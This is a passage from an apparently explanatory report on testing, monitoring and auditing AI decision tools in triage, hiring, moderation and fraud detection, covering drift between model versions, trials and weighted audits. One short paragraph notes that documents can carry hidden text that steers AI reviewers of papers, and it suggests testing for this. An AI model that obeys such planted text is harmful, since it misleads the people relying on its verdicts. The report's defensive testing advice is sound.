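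A reviewer who sees only the cases a model flags cannot catch the ones it misses. Suppose the triage tool catches 96% of emergencies and a nurse, judging independently, catches 80%. If the nurse reviews only flagged patients, and a patient gets immediate treatment only when both agree, together they catch 0.96 × 0.80, or about 77%, which is fewer than either would alone. If either one's judgment is enough, so that the nurse can also send unflagged patients straight to a doctor, they catch 1 − (0.04 × 0.20), or about 99%, but with more false alarms.

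People whom a system ranks low may not know that anyone made a decision about them. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, families whom the teams chose not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The researchers calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-benefit payments, addresses this problem by keeping ordinary review for some cases that the AI has not flagged. In most of the jurisdictions where both approaches met the target for payment errors, this combination cost less than review based on risk scores alone. Reviewers of unflagged cases should not be told that the tool passed them, because that information would also act as advice.

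## Changes after the system is put into use

A test result holds for the cases, instructions and model that the tester used. Once a system is in use, applicants change how they write, different cases arrive, and the provider replaces the model. Any of these changes can make a sound result out of date without anyone in the organisation noticing.

### Applications written with language models

A well-tailored application used to be evidence of an applicant's ability, because tailoring took effort and able applicants were more willing to make it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how ChatGPT changed this signal on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people bid for short jobs. They collected 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from 2021 to 2024 and used a language model to score how closely a large share of them addressed the job. Before ChatGPT's release, a score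 one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. By 2024, it helped only as much as bidding about $15 less. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, people had tended to spend less time on the higher-scoring ones.

In a simulated market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, a greater loss than the data show, and they depend on a model used to infer ability from workers' effort and bids.

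Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the April 2023 launch of the same AI tool in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, even for letters written without the tool, probably because employers could not tell which letters were written with it. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers.

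Applicants' use of AI does not always make evaluators less accurate. In experiments on hiring and start-up investing, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, found that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators' judgements of expertise 4% to 9% less accurate overall, but more accurate for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. They argue that AI hides differences in expertise when it helps weak applicants most and reveals them when it helps experts most. Among applicants from those countries, it helped experts more, perhaps by removing a language barrier.

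All three studies concern human evaluators, but a language model that reads the same letters faces the same loss of information. An employer can check whether the letters still help by scoring recent applicants of known quality with and without them. If the AUROC is no higher with the letters, they add nothing to the ranking. Similarly, Qian and Yu (2026) find in a theoretical analysis, *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, that the more applicants differ in their ability to polish what they submit, the closer the best rule comes to using only qualifications and work history.

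### Screeners that favour text like their own

A screening model may also favour applicants who used the same model to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models each write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that predated the widespread use of language models, working from the rest of each résumé. They then gave each model only its own summary and the human-written one, and had it pick the stronger.

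The larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82% after adjustment for measurable features of the writing. Self-preference is the probability that a model chooses its own text minus the probability that it chooses the human's, so GPT-4o, at 82%, chose its own about 91% of the time. In simulated shortlisting, summaries written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than human-written ones, depending on the occupation.

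Part of this is probably a general preference for AI-written prose. When both summaries came from language models, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference either way.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the other, they gave two small Llama models a vote alongside the main one. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the result if the two small models' votes were coin tosses. They would overrule the main model a quarter of the time, which would halve its bias.

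| Self-preference | No remedy | Told to ignore the source | Vote with two small models | Vote with two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the benefit of voting could therefore come from adding noise, which would also make the screener worse at finding good applicants. An employer should measure accuracy as well as bias before adopting voting.

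A model screening job applications is less influenced by which model wrote the cover letter when it sees the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the résumé, the largest gain was 0.12 points. The screeners' preference for their own letters ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

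Small differences in score can still decide who gets a place. Pagan and colleagues split the 50 candidates for each job into a stronger and a weaker half. When all the candidates used the same model to write their letters, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half. About 1.8 more fell out in the worst pairing, where the stronger candidates all used Llama 3.1 8B, a free model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. Real applicants would not divide so neatly, so the usual effect should be smaller. But the study had no human-written letters, and people who write their own may lose more.

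All nine screeners rewarded similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature of a letter. That similarity is close to the tailoring that Cui and colleagues found human employers had begun to discount. A language model doesn't learn from disappointing hires unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions, so it may keep rewarding tailored letters after tailoring has stopped being informative. An employer can measure the effect by having several models reword a sample of real applications without changing the facts, then counting how many decisions change.

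Some documents contain text meant to influence the model rather than inform a human reader. Researchers have shown that authors can steer AI reviews of scientific papers this way. The test set should include a few such documents, and the model should reach the same verdict on each with and without the added text.

### When the mix of cases changes

Precision can change even when the tool works exactly as before. If sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay fixed,

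precision = prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate].

The formula gives these results for the triage tool in the running example, which catches 96% of emergencies and wrongly flags 20% of other patients.

| Emergencies among arrivals | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 208 | 5% |
| 2% | 215 | 9% |
| 4% | 230 | 17% |
| 8% | 261 | 29% |

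The number of flags barely changes, but far fewer of them are correct. A doctor who is used to one real emergency in every six alerts may start to dismiss alerts when only one in twenty is real.

The mix of cases can shift quickly, as it did on Freelancer.com. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its earlier level. Suppose one applicant per job is suitable, and a screener flags 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged applicants who are suitable, would fall from 22% to 11% with no change in the model. AI was probably not the only reason applications increased, but precision would fall by the same amount whatever the cause.

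In practice the error rates often change too. A winter flu epidemic brings feverish patients who look ill but are not emergencies, which can raise the false-alarm rate. Under a new eligibility rule, a housing agency may see households unlike any in its test. A second hospital that starts using the system may write its notes differently.

The system's decisions also change the cases it ranks next. In the earlier example of 100 households and 20 homes, the model correctly chose 12 of the 30 households in serious need. Of the remaining 80 households, 18 are in serious need, so prevalence has fallen from 30% to 22.5%. The model ranked these 18 too low the first time and will probably do so again. A test on the original 100 would overstate how well the model chooses households for the next 20 homes.

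### New versions and edited prompts

Researchers noticed early that a service could change while its name stayed the same. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every day and every month. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved.

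A new version of a model can classify the same cases very differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models rate papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Running the same version twice on about 24 papers changed between one and five verdicts, so random variation explains little of these differences.

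Edits to the prompt also mattered, but less. Removing a sentence that told the model not to inflate or deflate its scores raised the acceptance rate by 8 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted left Opus 5.5's acceptance rate at 12% and raised Opus 4.6's from 82% to 92%, further from the target. An instruction is therefore an unreliable way to restore a threshold after an update.

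The two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers when software accepted the top 30% of each version's own ranking, compared with 32 using their ratings. But only about 12 of the 17 papers each version selected were the same, so nearly five places still depended on the version.

Some updates have smaller effects. In Guo's study, five of the eleven updates from one version to the next changed acceptance by 12 points or less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable difference in accuracy between adjacent releases of the MiniMax models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it tested affected how severely models marked essays, but the changes were not consistently towards stricter or more lenient marking, even within one company's models.

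An average can also hide what has gone wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three pairs of open models, each an older and a newer version, on scoring research proposals. Moving to the newer version replaced 37%, 39% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. In the worst pair, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each, so reading the justifications would not have revealed the fault. The same model still gave usefully varied scores in code review, so a test on that task would have missed the fault too.

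Zhang and Yang propose about 200 model calls on fixed cases to choose between three responses:

- If the new version gives nearly every case the same score, do not use it.
- If it changes the order of cases by more than two runs of the old version do, score every case again.
- If it has only become stricter or more lenient overall, adjust the threshold.

The researchers set the exact limits after seeing much of their data, and two later pairs of models are only a small test of those limits. The distinction is still useful. For example, if a housing agency scores half its waiting list in March with one version of a model and the other half in June with another, it cannot correct the order by adding a few points to every score in one half.

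### A monitoring routine

The hospital needs a fixed set of cases to rerun whenever the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes. It should also rerun the set on a schedule, because providers may update or retire a model without notice (*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025). Checking only the cases that seem most likely to change is not enough, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that reliably predicts which answers will get worse.

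The main result is the decision-flip rate, the share of cases whose decision differs between the old and new versions. Suppose the fixed set has 100 emergencies and 400 other patients, and the new version changes the decision for 12 of the emergencies and 20 of the others. If 2% of the hospital's actual patients are emergencies, the weighted flip rate is 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 5%, or about 5%. If two runs of the old version differ on 2% of cases, the update accounts for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

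When a new version classifies some cases differently, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If the new version misses 10 emergencies that the old one caught and catches only 2 that the old one missed, sensitivity has dropped from 96% to 88%. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Where places are limited, the hospital or agency should rerun whole pools of cases and count how many selected cases lose their place.

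The hospital cannot detect a change in its patients from a fixed set of cases, so it also needs a fresh random sample each month, with new reference answers. With 200 patients, it can measure a false-alarm rate of 20% to within about 6 percentage points. A sample of that size contains only about four emergencies, too few to estimate how often the system misses them, so that estimate needs a different sampling design. Comparing results from the fixed set and the monthly sample helps the hospital find the cause of a change in results.

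| Fixed set | Fresh sample | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions change | Any result | Model, prompt or software | Restore the earlier version and test the new one |
| Stable | Precision changes, error rates do not | Prevalence | Review the threshold and staffing |
| Stable | Error rates get worse | New kinds of cases, or people adapting | Run a new test on recent cases |
| Stable | Stable | No change large enough to detect | Continue |

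In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this use of fixed, human-labelled cases on AI products that a language model scores continuously. The method detected an unannounced change of scoring model in all 60 runs. When the scoring prompt was made stricter, the method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another.

Frequent checking increases the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the hospital runs an independent test every week at the usual 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). When Li repeated a standard test after every new case, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor's money starts at 1 and is not expected to grow if nothing has changed, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at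 most 1%, however often anyone checks. Testing weekly at the 0.1% level is simpler and keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 5%.

Li also found that a single monitor covering all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, whereas separate monitors did. The hospital should therefore track groups such as children and night arrivals separately, with a stricter alarm threshold for each group because running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

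The fixed set goes out of date. The two Opus versions differed by 14 points in acceptance on 21 papers from the previous year's conference and by 52 points on current papers, so a set of old cases would have badly understated the change. The hospital should add recent cases regularly and keep enough of the old ones for comparison. It should also keep the set private, because a case no longer tests a model's judgement once the model has seen it and its outcome. Given only the titles, Opus 5.5 named the first author for 27 papers with published decisions.

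The hospital should put the limits in writing before the first update. It might require a new test if the flip rate is more than 2 percentage points above that of two identical runs, and return to the earlier version if the new one misses at least five more emergencies. The example above would trigger both. The hospital can keep an open model on its own computers indefinitely, but a provider can withdraw a closed one, leaving no earlier version to restore. Before the withdrawal date, the hospital should therefore run the replacement alongside the old version without acting on the replacement's output. It should also keep enough trained nurses to triage without either version.

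## Trials and sampled audits of live decisions

Monitoring can show that a hospital's triage tool has changed, but not whether patients do better with the tool than without it. Finding that out requires a comparison in live use, which organisations can build up to in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The tool judges past cases | Errors against recorded answers | Whether live inputs look the same, and what staff would do |
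| Silent trial | The tool judges new cases, but staff do not act on its output | Errors, delays and crashes with live inputs | How staff and patients respond |
| Limited use | A few staff use the output under supervision | Whether people use it, and any obvious harms | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases, reviewers or sites get the tool | The tool's effect on outcomes | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

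Replay can cover very large numbers of past cases. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, drew pairs of notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits, and GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent child 73% of the time. With so many visits, the figure is precise to within about a percentage point, but it doesn't show what a nurse would have done with the model's answer. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation to learn more from old records. In its simplest form, the tester takes past cases in which staff did what the tool would have advised and reweights them to represent all cases, as Li, Raymond and Bergman did with interviewed applicants. The result can still be biased, because staff may have reacted to something missing from the records.

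In a silent trial, the tool receives the inputs that the live software assembles, and it cannot change the outcomes it is scored against. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* tested a statistical model this way on 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital over six months, storing its predictions where clinicians could not see them. In a variant at Singapore General Hospital, described in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors could consult a chatbot only after they had made their decisions. This gives a human decision and a model's answer for the same case, but only for cases that staff chose to ask about.

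Silent trials often omit the most useful measurement, which is whether the model's outputs match what was clinically true at the site. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer made this check. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. An international project called CANAIRI is now developing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

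Limited use can reveal that staff do not want the tool, which a replay or silent trial cannot. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that the tool was integrated safely in a four-week emergency department pilot, but that the number of clinicians using it fell steadily.

### Randomising cases, reviewers or sites

Randomising individual cases gives the most information per case, but it can mislead in two ways. A nurse who sees advice on half of the patients may apply what they learn from it to the other half, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Competition for beds can make the tool look more useful than it is. Suppose the tool moves ten patients ahead of ten equally ill patients in the comparison group. The trial will show shorter waits with the tool, although the hospital has only changed who waits.

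Randomising nurses stops them from carrying lessons from one system to the other, but patients under the two systems still compete for beds. Randomising whole shifts removes most of that competition, because everyone who arrives during a shift is under the same system, but nurses who work both kinds of shift can still carry lessons over. Randomising whole hospitals deals with both problems, as long as few nurses work at more than one. This requires a larger trial, because patients at the same hospital resemble each other.

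Even a trial that randomises patients must be large if the outcome is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates, each group needs about

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² cases,

where *p* is the average of the two rates. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4% in the share of emergencies that wait too long takes about 560 emergencies per group. At a prevalence of 2%, that means 28,000 arrivals per group.

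### When withholding or varying the tool is ethical

In a silent trial, patients get the care they would have had anyway, so withholding an unproven tool does not wrong them. An ethical problem arises when the tool is right and the staff are wrong, for example when it flags a heart attack in a patient whom the nurse has sent to the ordinary queue. The hospital can record the nurse's decision and then have a doctor outside the triage team check the most serious disagreements immediately. It can then no longer observe how those few patients would have fared without the check, but it can still compare the tool's decisions with the nurse's.

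Ethics review practices vary. Singapore General Hospital classed its chatbot study as quality assessment and did not require review. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent evaluations typically qualify for a faster form of review, but the ethics board must still decide whether the system is a medical device.

Randomisation is defensible while informed people disagree about whether the tool helps, if both groups get at least ordinary care and an independent committee can stop the trial. Once there is strong evidence that the tool prevents serious harm, the hospital should no longer withhold it. The hospital could still compare two thresholds if doctors and patients consider both reasonable.

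If a housing agency's model cannot consistently rank the households near the cut-off, a lottery among them is as fair as any other method, and it lets the agency compare how similar households fare with and without a home. It would be wrong to deny a home to a household in clearly greater need just to obtain the same data.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Few trials of this kind exist. A brief search of PubMed, arXiv and the web in late 2026, with one to three queries each on triage, referral, hiring and moderation, found no randomised trial of a language model in triage or moderation, but it was too limited to establish that there are none. Other counts also suggest that trials are scarce. *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics* found 23 relevant trials in an American registry in March 2025, none of which had reported results. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers could link only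 2.5% of 1,357 medical AI devices of all kinds authorised in the United States to a registered prospective trial.

**Clinical advice in Kenya.** *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model that advised clinicians by commenting on their notes, rather than triaging patients. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three-year diplomas, to work with or without the model. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

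The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups had patients from different clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the model, and at another only 90 of 675 did. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the result depends so heavily on the adjustment that it is less reliable than the number of patients suggests. Experts also rated the notes written with the model as clearly better, so the model would have appeared successful in a trial that measured only note quality.

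The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the model. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe but acknowledge that the trial could not rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's high-severity alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

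An audit without a comparison group supports narrower conclusions than a trial with one. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a tool in 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In another count, 118 records had a risk in the clinician's first notes that was gone after the tool gave its advice. One dangerous prescription can outweigh many small corrections, so the similar totals do not mean that the tool did as much harm as good.

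Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,138 patients at two hospitals in China to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support or go straight to the specialist. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a referral report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Because patients also spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, it saved specialists time but took patients about two minutes longer overall.

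Specialists rated the chatbot's reports as far more useful than the comparison reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. The main outcomes were consultation time and people's ratings, not whether patients got the right care. Tao and colleagues found that a classifier could not tell apart the specialists' notes on the two groups of patients. They take this as evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's suggestions, but this test would miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a specialist accepted.

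**Job interviews.** *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment company with which two of the paper's four authors are affiliated. The company's language model interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. One experiment, with 1,108 applicants who completed the interview, randomized whether the recruiter considering each applicant saw the model's report. Hiring managers who did not know about the experiment then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. They passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

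In the other experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, a random group had to complete the interview. The pass rate among finalists from that group was 20 percentage points higher, with an interval from about −3 to 43. However, three-quarters of the applicants invited to the interview did not complete it, and the pass rate among finalists excludes good applicants who left. Aka and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI-scored interview especially deterred women and the best-qualified applicants. Neither of their own experiments measured how well people did the job.

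**Moderation on Nextdoor.** The closest evidence on moderation concerns older classifiers. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of a filter on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the 2022 trial, the filter hid offensive comments only after a user had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. In the trial that began in 2023, software scored posts almost as soon as they appeared, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. In both trials, the filter had no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they wrote or how much offensive content they posted.

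Both trials randomised viewers, so the filter hid an author's offensive posts from viewers in the filtered group whichever group the author was in. The trials therefore could not show whether losing an audience deters authors, but randomising whole neighbourhoods could. The outcomes also did not include how many inoffensive posts the filter hid, though hiding them is the main harm a moderation tool can do by mistake.

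### Auditing the cases that the tool did not flag

Once a system is in use, an organisation can check a sample of its decisions. If auditors look only at flagged cases, they can measure precision but cannot find the cases the system missed.

Suppose a bank's tool judges 10,000 payments and flags 500 as fraud. Auditors check random samples of both groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
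| Payments | 500 | 9,500 |
| Audited | 200 | 400 |
| Fraud among those audited | 120 | 2 |
| Payments that each audited one represents | 2.5 | 23.75 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 300 | 47.5 |

The estimated sensitivity, also called recall, is 300 / (300 + 47.5), or 86%. Without the weights, it would be 120 / 122, or 98%.

An estimate based on two cases is very imprecise. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 400 is 0.06% to 1.8%, which corresponds to between 6 and 170 missed frauds and a sensitivity between about 64% and 98%. These ranges reflect only sampling uncertainty, and the auditors can also make mistakes. If they wrongly called 1 in 200 honest payments fraudulent, they would find two "misses" on average even if the tool had missed nothing, so someone else should check both cases.

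Finding no misses is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of the unflagged payments is fraudulent, the chance that *n* random audits find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**, and the limit in the hospital's test set came from it. After 300 audits without a miss, about 1% of the unflagged payments could still be fraudulent.

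This is 1% of the unflagged payments, not of the frauds. It would amount to 95 missed frauds among the 9,500 unflagged payments, and the tool's sensitivity would be only 76%. The hospital's triage tool misses 4% of emergencies, but only about one unflagged patient in 1,000 is an emergency. A random audit of 300 unflagged patients would find no missed emergencies about three times in four. The hospital would need to audit about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

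### Choosing where to look

Auditors can find more misses by checking more of the cases where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the cases into groups (strata), sample at random within each group, and weight each group's results by its size. The hospital could make one stratum of the unflagged patients who returned within three days and audit all of them.

The bank could use the tool's scores. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,500 unflagged payments scored just below the threshold, and 2.5% of these are fraudulent, compared with 0.125% of the other 8,000. If the auditors check 200 from each stratum, the standard error of the estimated number of missed frauds falls from about 34 to 26. That is as precise as about 670 audits chosen at random from the whole group. The ideal number of audits in each stratum is proportional to

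size of stratum × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of fraud in it. Here this gives 181 and 219, so an even split is nearly ideal.

Sampling equally from each stratum can also be a poor choice. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.5 answered exam questions correctly by sorting its answers into strata by stated confidence and checking a sample. Most answers fell into a few strata. With 200 human labels, sampling equally from each stratum gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, while sampling in proportion to stratum size gave 2.5. The stated confidence was not well calibrated, but this did not bias the estimate because the confidence was used only to form the strata.

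Stratifying reduces the typical error more than the worst-case error. If the bank audits 200 of its 8,000 low-scoring payments and finds no fraud, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 1.5%, or 120 missed frauds among the 8,000. To lower that limit, the bank has to audit more of the payments that look safe.

An audit is also less informative when its cases are related. A fraudster who finds a way past the tool will use the same method repeatedly, so payments from one account tend to be correlated. Suppose the 400 unflagged payments come from 100 accounts, four from each, and the correlation within an account is 0.3. They then provide about as much information as 210 independent payments, according to the formula for effective sample size. The bank should sample one payment per account or treat the account as the unit when it calculates the interval.

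### How the audit sample changes precision

Two studies from October 2026 show the effects of choosing test cases unevenly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports audits of an automatic scorer that decides whether a model's answer about an invented film, city or scientist makes an unsupported claim. One audit of 550 answers concentrated on difficult cases. Another covered 288, with equal numbers from each model and each type of prompt. The table gives the scorer's precision for three types of prompt.

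| Type of prompt | Difficult cases | Representative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 68% | 79% |
| Neutral | 67% | 96% |
| Authority | 63% | 97% |

The three types reversed order, although the scorer was the same. The samples were small and the intervals often overlapped, so the reversal may be partly chance. Another language model supplied the reference labels, which could also be wrong. But a bank that audited mainly its hardest alerts would have the same problem, and would need to weight the result to estimate precision across all its alerts.

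In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sample to reduce the number of requests needed to test language models on rare cases of money laundering. Their higher-prevalence test set has 1,015,669 synthetic transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) are illicit. Giving each one to a language model would take over a million requests, so the researchers kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and only 2,502 legitimate ones. These were the 363 that conventional models rated most suspicious, plus a random sample of the others. Each sampled transaction has a weight of one divided by its chance of selection.

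A tool that flagged everything would have a precision of 33.3% on this subset, but 0.123% on the full set. The weights recover the correct figure. They also make the results sensitive to single errors. Each ordinary legitimate transaction in the sample represents about 470 others on average, so one false alarm on such a transaction counts as about 470. In the researchers' checks with conventional models, the estimates were usually close, but the 95% intervals for F1 were 27 to 55 percentage points wide.

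After weighting, seven open language models did about as well as flagging everything. This is poor evidence about the models because the prompts never said which transaction to judge, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases the text did not include that transaction. The researchers have released corrected prompts but have not tested them. The method also starts from a set in which every illicit transaction is already known. A bank has no such list for live payments, so it can use the same weighting but still has to search for illicit ones among the payments it did not flag.

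### Using a model to extend a human audit

Human labels are expensive, so an organisation may want a second model to judge the cases that people have no time to check. If the judge's own sensitivity and false-alarm rate are known, the tester can correct for its errors:

true share = (share the judge marks − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% examines the bank's 9,500 unflagged payments. It will mark about 232 (2.44%) as fraud. The formula gives (2.44 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.5%, which is correct. But if the bank had measured the false-alarm rate as 1.6%, it would estimate 90 missed frauds, and if it had measured 2.4%, it would estimate 4. To measure the rate to within 0.4 points, people would have to check about 4,700 honest payments, more than ten times the 400 in the original audit.

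Choi and colleagues found that language models used as judges seldom save human work, even when correct answers are common. Eight models judged each other's answers, in 56 pairings. Under ideal conditions, using the judge required fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 pairings on one exam and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer.

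Adding LLM judges may not improve accuracy. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, found that on one set of human preferences, a panel of seven was slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

A judge can also distort a comparison between groups. In Crayton's study, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 percentage points by the automatic judge's scores but 2.3 by the reference labels, because the judge's errors differed between the prompts. An employer that used a model to judge a discrimination audit would likewise find a false gap if the model made more mistakes about one group. People should therefore check the judge's scores on matched cases from both groups, as well as its overall accuracy.

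A safer use of a model judge is to choose which cases people audit. The bank could divide the payments into two strata, the 232 that the judge marked and the remaining 9,268, and have people check a random sample of each. A poor judge would then waste some of the auditors' time but would not bias the estimate.

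## Legal requirements for testing and audit

An organisation that tests its system can usually keep the results private. Some laws now require testing, and one requires an outside audit, but each law leaves important errors unmeasured.

| | Who must test | What they measure | Who sees the results | What stays unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers, through an independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The public, in summary | Accuracy; gaps by age or disability |
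| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mainly the system's supplier | Accuracy, robustness and bias, by measures the supplier chooses | Regulators on request; buyers get accuracy figures | How often staff accept wrong advice |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | The agency | Expected performance and risks in real use | Mainly the agency and the White House budget office | No fixed measure of misses or group gaps |
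| California, employment rules | Nobody, but testing counts as evidence | Whatever the employer chooses | A court, if someone sues | Anything the employer does not test |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Nobody | No prescribed measure | Applicants get notices, not test results | Error rates and group gaps |

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), employers that use such software have had to commission an independent audit every year since 5 July 2023, publish a summary of it and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500.

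If the tool gives a yes-or-no answer, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it gives a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The median is a poor cut-off for an employer with few openings. In the earlier example of two groups with different spreads of scores, the published ratio would be 1.00, but the ratio at the strictest cut-off was 0.42.

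The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks good applicants.

The city's law does not cover many tools. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply. But Wilson and colleagues found that people who are free to ignore a recommendation may still follow it. Outsiders cannot easily tell an employer the law does not cover from one that is breaking it, because neither publishes anything.

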